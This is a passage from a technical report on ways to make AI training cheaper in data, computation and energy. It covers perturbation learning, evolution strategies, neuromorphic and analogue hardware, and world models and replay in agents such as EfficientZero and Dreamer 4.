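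The small network's gradients were −6, +2, −1 and −2. If the random signs are +, +, − and +, the loss changes by −6 + 2 + 1 − 2 = −5 for each unit of ε, and the four estimates are −5, −5, +5 and −5. The second and third have the wrong sign. Averaging the estimates over all 16 combinations of signs would give the exact gradients.

Suppose a network has a million weights, each with a gradient of 0.001. The typical noise in one estimate is about 1, a thousand times the gradient. Reducing the noise to the size of the gradient requires averaging about a million trials. Each trial needs a forward pass, at 2 FLOP per weight, so the trials take around 330,000 times as much compute as finding the exact gradients with backpropagation. Taking many tiny steps in noisy directions, instead of averaging before each step, needs about as many trials.

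Perturbing neurons instead of weights makes the estimate less noisy. A layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand neurons has a million weights but only a thousand activities to perturb, so the squared noise is a thousand times smaller. The learner can then calculate each weight's change from its neuron's estimate and the input that the weight carried. Even so, perturbation reached only 39.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the comparison by Lv and colleagues.

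The noise falls much further if the learner measures more than the final loss. *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (Ikemoto, 2026) used random fluctuations to estimate how strongly each neuron affects the neurons in the next layer. The network stayed within two percentage points of backpropagation on a subset of handwritten digits. But the method uses these estimates to send errors backward, so it loses the main simplification of perturbation learning.

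### Evolution strategies for language models

Evolution strategies apply the same idea to a population. The program makes many copies of a network, randomly perturbs the weights of each, scores the copies and moves the original weights towards the perturbations that scored well. Creating and running the copies used to be impractical for large networks because each copy needed its own full set of altered weights.

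*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that needs far less computation for each copy. It draws one random number for each input and one for each output of a layer, and perturbs each weight by the product of its two numbers. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that takes 8,192 random numbers instead of one for each of the 16.8 million weights. All the copies can share the main multiplication by the original weights, and each adds only a small correction. With large populations and models with billions of parameters, this made training about a hundred times faster than with ordinary evolution strategies.

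These simpler perturbations add almost no extra noise. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) calculates that they increase the variance by only 0.098% in a layer of width 4,096, under a simplified model of the loss. EGGROLL makes each trial take less computation, but it doesn't reduce the number of trials, because the noise from changing so many weights at once remains.

That matters most in pretraining, where the network starts from random weights. Sarkar and colleagues pretrained only a tiny model, with 6 layers and 256 units per layer, to predict text one character at a time. With a population of 1,048,576, the model reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained with backpropagation on batches of the same size. But training it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

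This could mean that extra computation let the network learn more from the same text, as it did with q0. But the two networks had different designs, and the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent instead of the adaptive methods that language-model developers normally use. Both scores are also poor, since English carries only about one bit of new information per letter. With a population of two, the result was much worse, and the researchers concluded that methods comparing only two versions of a network are unsuitable for pretraining.

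All of EGGROLL's results on models with billions of parameters come from fine-tuning. EGGROLL brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 35% accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle, while GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that uses backpropagation, reached 23% with the same hardware and running time. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, after 12 hours of EGGROLL training on 32 GPUs. On Qwen models, EGGROLL performed about as well as GRPO.

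One of these experiments used 8,192 attempts per update for a model with 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the noise formula seems to require. Malladi and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models with perturbations in 2023, offered an explanation: after pretraining, only a small number of directions in weight space strongly affect the loss, so the effective n is much smaller than the number of parameters. GRPO is also easier to match than backpropagation in pretraining. Like the perturbation method, it usually learns from a single score for each attempt, so its gradients are noisy, whereas in pretraining backpropagation gets a precise error for every token.

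Kaya and Hashemi improved the method again with LOO-ROLL, which scores each perturbation once instead of testing it in both directions. At equal running time, it beat EGGROLL in eleven of fourteen tests and did not lose significantly in any. The tests used models with up to 14 billion parameters, but they covered only post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Evolution strategies are therefore a serious alternative for reinforcement learning on an existing model, but there is no comparable evidence that they can make pretraining cheaper.

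### Do biological rules need fewer examples?

Most of this work tries to match backpropagation's accuracy rather than reduce the data it needs, but a group at Bar-Ilan University in Israel has directly claimed to reduce the data needed. Uzan, Sardi and colleagues (2019), in *Biological learning curves outperform existing ones in artificial intelligence algorithms*, simulated perceptrons (networks with a single layer of weights) whose inputs arrived at different times, as spikes do in a brain. One perceptron, the student, learned to imitate another, the teacher.

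In the ordinary version of this problem, the best achievable error is proportional to N/p, where N is the number of inputs and p is the number of examples. Ten times as many inputs require ten times as many examples to reach the same error. In the simulations, the error depended on p but not on N. If that held for real tasks, the data multiplier would grow with the size of the input and could become very large.

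But the simulated task was unusually favourable. The teacher produced a series of spikes for each example, which carries more information than a single label. The teacher's weights also changed during training, by the same adaptation rule as the student's, and many weights in both networks moved to the same extreme values. In a version where only the dendrites adapted, the error fell even without a step to correct the student's mistakes, because the two networks kept hitting the same upper and lower limits until they matched. Labels for photographs, by contrast, don't come from a network that changes along with the learner. Uzan and colleagues also described their results for networks with a hidden layer as preliminary.

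The same group later tried real data. In *Brain experiments imply adaptation mechanisms which outperform common AI learning algorithms* (Sardi, Vardi and colleagues, 2020), they found that cultured neurons adapted much faster when stimulated five times a second instead of once a second or less. They turned this into a rule for the step size η of each weight:

new η = old η × e^(−τ) + A × tanh(β × gradient),

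where τ, A and β are constants and tanh limits the gradient's influence to between −1 and +1. When successive gradients have the same sign, the steps grow. The network still gets its gradients from backpropagation, so this is a change to gradient descent, not a replacement for the backward pass.

After seeing 300 handwritten digits once, a network with 30 hidden units classified 54% of new digits correctly with the new learning rules, compared with 43% with a standard rule. That is an improvement, but giving each new digit the label of the most similar training image typically gets around 80% with this many examples. The order of the examples also mattered more than the learning rule. Accuracy rose to 67% when the researchers presented the digits in groups of ten that contained each digit once, and keeping the labels in a fixed order raised it to 70%. The researchers tuned six or seven settings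 for the new rules and three for the standard one. Engineers had used similar step-size rules since the 1980s.

The study's only images were handwritten digits, and nobody seems to have reproduced either of the group's gains on a larger task. Song and colleagues' experiments with settling networks remain better evidence that a different learning rule can help a network learn from less data, but those networks do send errors backward.

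## How much could a new learning rule save, on today's chips or on others?

No local learning rule has matched backpropagation on a large task. If one reached the same accuracy as backpropagation from the same number of examples, its data multiplier, k, would be 1, so any saving would have to come from less computation per example or less energy for the same computation.

### At most three times less computation

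Backpropagation takes 6 FLOP per weight per example, 2 of which are used to pass errors back. A rule that needs no backward errors takes 4, or 1.5 times fewer than backpropagation. If working out the weight changes also took no computation, only the 2 FLOP for the output would remain, or 3 times fewer. Training would then take the same computation as running the finished model once over the same text. A network can't learn from an example without processing it, so a new rule can't reduce computation more than 3 times as long as every weight takes part.

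A threefold reduction in computation would bring Grok 4's training from 5 × 10^26 to about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is still about 170 times the estimate for a human lifetime. Many existing alternatives to backpropagation need more computation than backpropagation does, because they add settling steps, extra neurons or repeated trials.

A larger saving requires training on fewer examples or using fewer of the network's weights for each example. Brains use only some of their connections at a time, with most synapses silent at any moment. According to *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026), a brain with twice as many neurons uses only about twice as much energy. In an artificial network that connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next, doubling the number of units in each layer quadruples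 the number of multiplications.

Developers already use backpropagation to train sparse language models, which send each token through only a small part of the network. A new rule would add to the saving from sparsity only if it worked with even fewer active weights.

### Memory, waiting and traffic

A local rule could discard a layer's activity as soon as the layer had changed its weights, whereas backpropagation has to store it until the error comes back. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derived a formula for the memory that one transformer layer needs for this:

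bytes = s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s / h).

Here s is the number of tokens in a sequence, b is the number of sequences the chips process together, h is the number of values the layer holds for each token, and a is the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that compare tokens with one another. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with 96 heads and 12,288 values per token. For a single sequence of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives 2.9 gigabytes per layer and 275 gigabytes for the whole network. An Nvidia A100, the chip Korthikanti's team used, holds 80 gigabytes.

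Engineers can already save much of this memory by keeping only the input to each layer and recomputing the rest when the error arrives. That takes one extra forward pass, or 2 FLOP on top of the usual 6, and Korthikanti and colleagues found that it made training take 30 to 40% longer. In GPT-3, however, 80 of every 114 bytes hold comparisons between tokens, which take little computation to repeat. Recomputing only those saves most of the memory with much less extra computation.

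| Method, for one sequence in GPT-3 | Memory for activity | FLOP per weight per token |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, storing everything | 275 gigabytes | 6 |
| Recomputing only the comparisons between tokens | 82 gigabytes | just over 6 |
| Recomputing everything inside each layer | about 8 gigabytes | 8 |
| A rule local to each transformer layer | about 3 gigabytes | 4 to 6 |

The range in the last row depends on whether errors still travel between the several sets of weights inside a layer. Korthikanti and colleagues combined selective recomputation with a better way of dividing the activity among chips. On models with up to a trillion parameters, this cut the memory for activity fivefold and removed over 90% of the extra running time from recomputation, leaving at most 4%. A local rule would reduce that memory further, but activity would no longer be the main problem. GPT-3's weights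 take 350 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. Standard training keeps about 12 more bytes per weight for a precise copy and two running averages, which adds another 2.1 terabytes. A local rule that kept the same averages would need all of that memory too.

Smaller experiments have achieved moderate savings. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Training of Physical Neural Networks*, a review of training on unusual hardware, that splitting a network into independently trained blocks divides its memory use by roughly the number of blocks. One three-block network used 2.8 times less memory. *Toward On-Chip Training of Spiking Neural Networks for Dense Event-Based Vision* (2026) reports that local learning cut peak memory by 39.6% in networks processing signals from a camera that records only changes in brightness. It also made the network better at estimating motion, though not at labelling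 the parts of a scene.

Local rules would also let layers learn at the same time, since none would have to wait for an error from the layers above. Engineers already avoid most of this waiting by cutting each batch into pieces and feeding the pieces through the layers one after another. With eight groups of layers and 64 pieces, each group is idle for 7 of every 71 time slots, or about 10%.

Korthikanti and colleagues trained a model with 530 billion parameters on 2,240 chips, which ran at 54.2% of their theoretical maximum speed. A local rule that removed every delay would have made the run at most 1.85 times faster. If the rule also needed only 4 FLOP per weight instead of 6, the run would have been about 2.8 times faster. Recomputing less had already raised the chips' speed from 42.1% to 54.2% of the maximum, a 29% gain that didn't need a new learning rule.

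A local rule would also save only a limited amount of traffic between chips. For each sequence in GPT-3, a group of layers passes about 50 megabytes of activity forward and receives 50 megabytes of errors back, and a local rule would remove only the errors. Developers also usually train several copies of a model on different text and average their weight changes after every batch. Each copy of GPT-3 has to share 350 gigabytes of changes, at 2 bytes per weight. With a local rule, developers would still have to keep the copies' weights the same.

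### Twenty watts for twenty years

A brain that runs on 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. If Grok 4 was trained on chips that each draw 700 watts and sustain 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the chips used about 240 million kilowatt-hours, enough to run 70,000 brains from birth to age 20. The rest of the servers and the cooling could double that. But xAI can copy the trained model any number of times, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

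The factor of 70,000 is the product of two ratios, one for the number of operations and one for the energy each operation uses. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 20 years, and Grok 4's training took 800 times as many. Each operation uses about 1.75 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on the chip and 0.02 in the brain, a ratio of nearly 90. If the brain instead performs 10^14 FLOP per second, the ratios become 8,000 and 9. A better learning algorithm can reduce only the number of operations. Reducing the energy per operation requires different hardware.

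Two and a half of these chips would reach 10^15 FLOP per second and draw 1,750 watts. That is less than a hundredth of the 200 kilowatts in Byrnes's rough estimate, so the hardware gap is much smaller than the factor of 10,000 he gave. If Flourish built a 50-watt device as fast as one of these chips, the device would use one-fourteenth of the energy.

Larger ratios usually compare something other than training energy. Chiel and colleagues note that the brain uses over a million times less power than the world's largest supercomputer, but we can't work out the energy a training run takes from a supercomputer's power draw. They also cite an estimate that imitating a human brain in biological detail would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. Copying the brain can save energy only if engineers find out which details they can leave out.

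### Why moving a number costs more than multiplying it

A chip that uses 1.75 picojoules per FLOP, including the energy for all its other work, takes 3.5 picojoules to multiply an input by a weight and add the result to a total. *Lonic* (2026), which describes a design for a training chip, uses a figure of 5.7 picojoules for moving one bit from a common type of external memory. At that rate, fetching a 16-bit weight takes about 91 picojoules, 26 times as much as using it. Fetching takes more energy because the signal has to charge the wires between the memory and the processor, which are far longer than the wires inside an arithmetic circuit.

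If a graphics card uses each fetched weight for 1,000 tokens, the energy for fetching falls to 0.09 picojoules per use. A learner with a single stream of experience would have to fetch each weight and write it back every time. That would take 182 picojoules per weight before any arithmetic, about 17 times the energy of an ordinary training step. More brain-like learning could therefore use much more energy on a graphics card. Al Mubasher and Awad likewise point out that sparse local updates make poor use of chips optimised for large, dense batches.

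Neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of nervous systems, have many small processors that sit next to small memories and work only when a spike arrives. *NeuroTrain* (2026) explains that these chips have limited ability to coordinate the whole network at once, which makes it hard to send errors over long distances or keep forward and backward weights equal. A local rule needs only what is already stored beside each processor.

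In *ENCL* (2026), spiking networks trained with a local rule drew 6 to 48% less power than the same kind of network trained with backpropagation through time, which has to store activity from earlier moments. Some published estimates of savings are far larger. *Signal-Adaptive Trust Regions for Gradient-Free Optimization of Recurrent Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) estimates that training a spiking network on a neuromorphic chip takes 5.7 to 45.6 kilojoules, 400 to 3,200 times less than the 18.4 megajoules for a standard network on a graphics card. The graphics-card figure is a measurement, but the researchers calculated the neuromorphic range by counting operations and multiplying by published values for Loihi, a neuromorphic chip from Intel. The two networks also learned by different methods.

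The energy saving in that estimate would come partly from how rarely neurons fire. Handling one spike at one synapse takes 23.6 picojoules on Loihi, about seven times as much as a multiplication and an addition on a busy graphics card. But only one neuron in 40 fires at each step, so the average is 0.6 picojoules per connection, about a sixth of the graphics card's figure. The rest of the claimed advantage probably comes from the different training method and from the graphics card running far below full speed on a small network.

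### Computing with resistors and light

Analogue hardware can avoid moving the weights. A memristor is a component that keeps the electrical conductance set by the last pulse, so it can store a weight. If the input is a voltage across the memristor, the current through it equals the voltage times the conductance. Connecting many memristors to one wire adds their currents. The array therefore multiplies and adds where the weights are stored.

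Backpropagation doesn't suit such an array well, because errors have to pass through it in reverse and some other memory has to hold the activity in the meantime. Changing the weights is also hard, because the usual method of applying a pulse, checking the result and correcting it takes a lot of energy and wears out the memristors. Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, avoided both problems by training arrays with versions of Forward-Forward, which needs no backward pass, and changing each weight with a single weak pulse that only lowers a conductance. Each weight was the difference between two memristors' conductances, so a pulse could raise or reduce the weight depending on which memristor received it. The system ignored small changes and used only the direction of large ones.

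The task was to tell apart four species of bear in photographs. An ordinary network, trained on ImageNet and running in software, turned each photograph into 32 numbers for the memristors to classify. With up to 8,064 memristors in two layers, the two forward-only rules classified 89.5% and 89.6% of the photographs correctly, compared with 90.0% for backpropagation on the same devices, a difference within the statistical uncertainty. Physical memristors stored the weights, but a computer read them and did the multiplications. In an experiment with one layer, the circuit did the multiplications itself and reached 69.5% accuracy, though a computer still worked out whether to raise or lower each weight.

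The single pulses used 460 times less energy than the usual way of writing to memristors, but this figure doesn't show how the array compares with a graphics card. A more useful result is that learning took only 46% more energy than using the array without learning. With backpropagation on a conventional chip, learning from an example takes three times as much computation as processing it. But the array held only about 4,000 weights, roughly 40 million times fewer than GPT-3. Because the pulses only lower conductance, the memristors would also have to be reset from time to time during a long training run.

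Other physical systems have learned similarly small tasks. ETH Board's *Training algorithm breaks barriers to deep physical neural networks* describes a local rule that trained real acoustic and microwave systems, and a computer model of an optical one, to classify data such as vowel sounds and images. These systems were about as accurate as ones trained with methods based on backpropagation. Momeni and colleagues report that a network trained with a version of equilibrium propagation on a machine from the quantum-computing company D-Wave recognised handwritten digits as well as software did, although an outside memory had to store the network's states between the method's two phases.

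Optical hardware could save more energy as networks grow. In a digital chip, each multiplication takes a fixed amount of energy. In optical hardware, a detector needs only enough light to read the sum of all the products, so the light needed per product falls in proportion to 1/N for a sum of N products. Momeni and colleagues cite projections that optical hardware could run the language models of 2023 with about 100 times less energy than digital chips, and much larger models with 10,000 to 100,000 times less. These projections are for running a trained model and include the energy used to load weights from memory. For training, they say that physical gradient descent could "potentially" save four orders of magnitude, but no experiment has shown that on a large model.

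The review also describes an ideal training method for such hardware. It would work without a detailed model of the device, use less time and energy than training an ordinary network to the same accuracy, and tolerate differences between devices. No known method fully meets any of these requirements. The final version of *Training of physical neural networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) still describes the field as confined to small laboratory demonstrations.

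### Ten thousand times fewer calculations

Engineers at Northwestern University built a memtransistor, a single component that combines memory and processing, to imitate a circuit in the cerebellum. In this circuit, one signal grows as an input continues and another fades, so the two fall out of balance when something unexpected happens. Sangwan, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Cerebellum-Inspired Memtransistors Enable Emergent Differentiation for Hardware-Efficient Novelty Detection* that a network of these components detected irregular heartbeats with 10,000 times fewer operations than existing silicon-based approaches.

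According to Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control*, the team measured individual memtransistors and simulated a network of them. They then gave recordings of heartbeats to this network and to a standard transformer, and counted the calculations each needed. The comparison covers detecting one kind of event, not training. It also sets a specialised detector against a general-purpose network that does a lot of unnecessary work on this task. A small conventional program for heartbeats would be a harder test. In Northwestern University's *AI gets a cerebellum* (2026), the team's co-leader Mark Hersam lists learning and adapting over time among his plans for future work.

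### What learning costs a fly

Learning also takes a lot of energy in animals. *Energetically efficient learning in neuronal networks* (Pache and van Rossum, 2023) describes an experiment in which fruit flies learned to associate a smell with a mechanical shock and then received no more food. They starved to death about 20% sooner than they otherwise would have, even after the researchers allowed for the effects of the smell and the shock alone. Flies that still had food ate much more after learning. Researchers estimate from such experiments that a fly uses about 10 millijoules to store one bit, a million times as much as a solid-state drive uses.

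If a person used as much energy per bit stored as a fly does, storing the 10 gigabytes that Byrnes once guessed a human cortex holds would take about 220 kilowatt-hours, or 6% of the brain's energy over 20 years. That is plausible, since rats are separately estimated to use about 10% of the brain's energy to change synapses. Storing 100 gigabytes, Byrnes's later limit, would take over 60%, so either people store less than that or changing human synapses takes less energy than changing a fly's.

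The comparison with a solid-state drive is misleading, though, because a learner, unlike a drive, has to work out what to store. Training GPT-3 on the chips assumed above would take about 150,000 kilowatt-hours. If its knowledge fits into 100 gigabytes, as Byrnes guesses, that is roughly 0.7 joules per bit, or 70 times what a fly uses per bit.

Because learning costs so much, animals may have evolved ways to change fewer synapses. Pache and van Rossum tested three such methods in simulated networks that learned to recognise handwritten characters. They assumed that the energy for learning is proportional to the total size of all the weight changes:

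energy = sum of |new weight − old weight| over all synapses and steps.

Storing changes in a temporary form that takes little energy, and making them permanent only at the end, reduced the energy used to change synapses by a factor of 10 to 100. Changing only the synapses with the largest proposed changes would reduce it about a thousandfold in a network the size of a macaque's primary visual cortex. That could matter for hardware in which writing a weight takes a lot of energy, such as memristors. Changing fewer synapses would save little computation on a graphics card, because the program has to calculate every change before it can choose the largest.

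The third method did speed up training on an ordinary computer, by skipping the weight changes for any image that the network has never got wrong. Training was 1.2 times faster on the standard set of digits and 7.6 times faster on a set with four times as many images. The 7.6-fold speedup is above the threefold limit on computation, probably because the network changed its weights after every image. Rewriting all the weights takes time, and language-model developers already save that time by updating them only once per batch.

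## Do world models, replay and innate rewards explain fast learning?

No brain-inspired learning rule has yet greatly reduced the data a large network needs, so many researchers look for the brain's advantage elsewhere. A person can picture the result of an action without trying it, return to a memory long after the event, and explore something new before anyone offers a reward. Programs can do versions of all three. Most of the evidence on whether these abilities speed up learning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error.

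### Practising in a learned simulator

An agent that learns a game only from real attempts may have to fall into a pit many times before it avoids the pit reliably. With a world model, it can simulate most of those falls. The agent plays the real game for a while and trains a network, the world model, to predict the next state and reward from the current state and the chosen action. As *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains, it can then improve its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, entirely inside the world model. It needs the real game only to make the world model more accurate.

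Each round of practice starts from a remembered moment. The agent picks an action, the world model predicts what follows, and they repeat this for perhaps 15 steps. The program adds up the predicted rewards, plus an estimate of the rewards after the last step, and makes actions that led to high totals more likely.

Errors accumulate over a sequence of predicted steps. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a 15-step sequence is entirely right 86% of the time, and a 100-step sequence only 37%. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that the policy reaches only after it has improved.

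The brain seems to have something similar. Place cells in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories, fire when an animal is at a particular location. According to *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016), they appear to help animals learn about new surroundings and find their way to a target. One theory is that they form a predictive map, which records how often an animal starting from each place can expect to visit every other place soon.

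Suppose an animal always walks from room A to B and then to C, and weights each step into the future at 90% of the one before. From A, the map lists 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.81 for C. The value of being in A is the sum of each entry times the food in that room, so it is 0.81 if the only food is one unit in C. If that food moves to B, the animal can calculate the new value, 0.9, without walking the route again.

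*A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* (Yamazaki, 2026) simulates a map of this kind whose place cells cluster around rewards and objects, as real ones do. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen et al., 2026) proposes that the prefrontal cortex plans by combining representations of sequences with activity that settles into stable patterns. Both papers offer theories of how a brain might plan, but neither measures how much experience planning saves an animal.

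### Two hours of Atari

For machines, the saving is easier to measure. A standard test uses 26 Atari video games and allows an agent 100,000 moves in each, or about two hours of play. DeepMind gave its human games tester a similar amount of practice in 2015. Researchers convert each result to a common scale:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

An agent that plays at random gets 0, and one that matches the human gets 1.

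Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built EfficientZero V2, an agent that plans before every move. It turns the screen into a compact internal state, considers up to eight moves, and looks ahead with its world model, using more of its 16 simulated steps on the moves that look best. It then trains its policy to choose the moves the search rated best. It also searches again from old experience with the improved model, so late in training it can still learn something new from its first minutes of play.

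The agent's mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. It beat the human in 15 of the 26 games, but its scores varied greatly between games.

| Game | Human score | EfficientZero V2 | On the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Asterix | 8,503 | 61,810 | 7.4 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Alien | 7,128 | 1,558 | 0.19 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 99.8 | 0.001 |
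| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

Breakout and Demon Attack, a fast shooting game, together account for more than a third of the total. The LessWrong essay on unfair comparisons counts nine games in which the human beat every program Wang's team listed. Most of these games require a player to explore a large maze, wait for the right moment or act for a long time before getting any reward. The programs do best when rewards come quickly and often.

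An agent can also learn this fast without a world model. BBF, an agent that never plans or practises in imagination, had a mean of 2.25 in the same comparison, though its median was lower, at 0.92. DreamerV3, which does practise in imagination, had a mean of 1.12. BBF uses a large network, learns from each experience many times and, as a side task, predicts its own future internal states. Learning to predict may therefore provide much of the benefit, even when the agent never uses the predictions to plan.

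A commenter on the essay cites a 2021 program by Tsividis and colleagues that learned Atari-style games nearly as fast as people do. The program started with built-in concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals, and used them to build a model of each game and to plan. This is good evidence that a world model and strong prior knowledge together can produce fast learning, at least in simple games. However, the researchers wrote the prior knowledge by hand, and the program did not use deep learning.

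### Saving play or saving computation?

After each real move, EfficientZero V2 updates its networks once, using 256 stored sequences of five moves. If it runs a new 16-step search for each of the 1,280 positions in those sequences, it simulates about 20,000 moves for every real one.

Ye and colleagues reported that the first EfficientZero, built in 2021, nearly matched the performance that DQN, a standard agent without a world model, reached with 500 times as much play. But DQN updates only once every four moves, on a batch of 32 positions, so it learns from about eight positions per real move. If all the networks were the same size and a training step took as much computation as three forward passes, EfficientZero V2 would do roughly 700 times as much computation per move as DQN. With k around 500 and m around 700, k/m is close to one. These rough figures suggest that the agent needs far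 less play but saves little or no computation.

This is still little computation compared with what a brain performs. Wang and colleagues took 2.7 hours to run 100,000 updates for a simulated walking robot on a server with eight RTX 3090 graphics cards. In that time, the cards could perform at most about 3 × 10^18 FLOP at standard precision. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, it performs about 7 × 10^18 in two hours. The comparison is loose because Atari requires larger networks than the robot does.

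### Diamonds from recorded play

Minecraft is harder than most Atari games because a player has to gather wood, make tools, find iron and dig deep before reaching a diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get one, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds from scratch, without human recordings or a planned series of lessons. It needed up to 100 million steps, about 1,400 hours of play, and used simplified commands for making tools.

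In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent, Dreamer 4, on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, with no live play. The agent first learned to predict the video, then learned to imitate the players, and finally practised inside its own predictions. The researchers tested it in 1,000 new hour-long games and compared it with agents that only imitated.

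| Agent | Made a stone pickaxe | Made an iron pickaxe | Found a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, starting from random weights | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from Gemma 3, a model of images and text | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4, with practice in imagination | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Seven diamonds in 1,000 games is a first, but it is far from skilled play. Most of the improvement in making iron pickaxes came from learning to predict video, before the agent practised in imagination. That practice then raised the success rate by a factor of 1.7. As with BBF, much of a world model's benefit may come from the prior it gives the network.

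Dreamer 4 compares more impressively with VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that learned by imitating 270,000 hours of web videos. VPT never made even a wooden pickaxe in this test, and Dreamer 4 used about 100 times less data. Its world model captured most of the effect that actions have on the game using recordings of the players' key presses for only 100 of the 2,541 hours. A robot could perhaps learn the same way from plentiful ordinary video and a small amount of its own experience.

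Dreamer 4's world model has 1.6 billion parameters and makes four passes over 256 tokens to generate each frame. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token and 20 frames a second, each generated second takes about 6.6 × 10^13 FLOP. Hafner and colleagues don't report the total for training. If a run took 48 hours on 256 of their chips at 40% of full speed, it would use about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 9 × 10^14 for each second of the 2,541 hours of recorded play. That would be close to the middle estimate of a brain's computation per second, though a person would need far fewer hours of practice to do better.

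The simulator's memory is also limited to 9.6 seconds, and items in the imagined inventory sometimes change for no reason. The 2026 survey of video models describes two newer systems that address other problems. Horizon Imagination generates several future frames in parallel to reduce the computation needed for long sequences, and World-VLA-Loop corrects a robot's simulator with recordings of what the latest policy does.

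Wayfarer, the agent in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), learns options, routines of several moves that it can choose as a unit, much as a person planning a trip thinks about catching a train rather than about each footstep. On a set of difficult Atari games, its scores, averaged over all of training, matched or exceeded DreamerV3's. But it played 200 million frames of each game, 500 times the two-hour limit, so this is progress on hard games more than on sample efficiency.

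World models alone haven't enabled self-driving systems to learn from as little driving data as people do. According to the LessWrong essay, Waymo and Tesla already train their systems inside learned world models, but still rely on far more driving data than a teenager needs. The small computer in the car may be part of the reason.

Language models don't usually practise in a learned simulator. When a developer trains one to write code, the model tries things in a real software environment and learns from the results. A commenter on the essay points out that running a program is often faster and more accurate than having a large network predict the outcome. World models are more likely to be useful where real attempts are slow or expensive, as in robotics or laboratory science.

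### A planner from Graz

Wolfgang Maass and Yukun Yang at Graz University of Technology instead based a planner on the hippocampus. idw's *Brain-inspired AI developed by Graz University of Technology* (2026) lists the three mechanisms they borrowed: a map that turns relations between things into directions, random generation of possible futures, and plans made from reusable parts.

A planner can use the direction of its goal to choose each step. Suppose it is at (0, 0) and its goal is at (3, 1), so the direction is (3, 1). A step east is (1, 0), a step north is (0, 1) and a step west is (−1, 0). To score a step, the planner multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adds the products. East scores 3, north 1 and west −3, so east looks best. The planner takes that step and checks again, as The Brighter Side of News' *Brain-inspired AI model adapts and plans without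 massive data centers* describes. Randomness lets it try other routes when the obvious one is blocked. If the goal changes, only the direction changes, so the planner doesn't need new training.

The same method works when the "places" are arrangements of objects. The team tested the system on finding routes in two dimensions, finding its position in abstract spaces with more dimensions, and assembling and taking apart block structures, according to 刘 (2026), *新AI模型将人脑高效工作逻辑提炼成算法*, a report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. *Neural sampling from cognitive maps supports goal-directed planning and imagination*, an earlier description of the model, calls its solutions heuristic, meaning they are often good but not guaranteed to be the best.

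These are small simulated problems, and the team says the work is at an early stage and isn't meant to replace language models. The newspaper reports that the planner uses far less energy than large networks, but it gives no figure, and the comparison is of limited use because a language model isn't a natural choice for stacking blocks. The result shows that a learned map can be reused for new goals with little effort, but nobody has shown that such a map could be learned for something as varied as human language.

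### Replaying the past

When a rat rests or sleeps after running through a maze, its place cells fire again in the same order as during the run. Lee and Wilson (2002) found that this replay was about 20 times faster than the original. Girardeau and colleagues (2009) interrupted the bursts of activity in which replay occurs, and the rats learned a maze more slowly. Replay therefore seems to help learning, perhaps by letting the rest of the brain learn gradually from an event that happened only once.

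Artificial agents have used a version of this for years. They store experiences in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, so each experience can contribute to many updates. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) calls the number of updates per real step the replay ratio. DQN has a ratio of 0.25, while BBF works best at 8. Simply raising the ratio can make a network overfit its early experiences, so BBF periodically resets part of its network.

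More computation per experience gives diminishing returns here too. Feigenbaum and colleagues trained five copies of BBF with separate replay buffers and averaged their estimates. This took 8.1 times as much computation and raised the average over the middle half of the results on the 26 Atari games from 0.84 to 0.96 of the human level. Making one network five times as wide took 14 times as much computation and lowered the score to 0.72.

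Byrnes objects to using imagined or replayed experience to explain away the gap between people and machines. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that played 40 million games of chess against itself. Even if later work showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have played the rest "in its head", he would still regard the 40 million games as an important fact about how the program learns. Also, people who are replaying a memory or imagining a chess game are mostly not paying attention to anything else, so this practice replaces new experience instead of adding to it.

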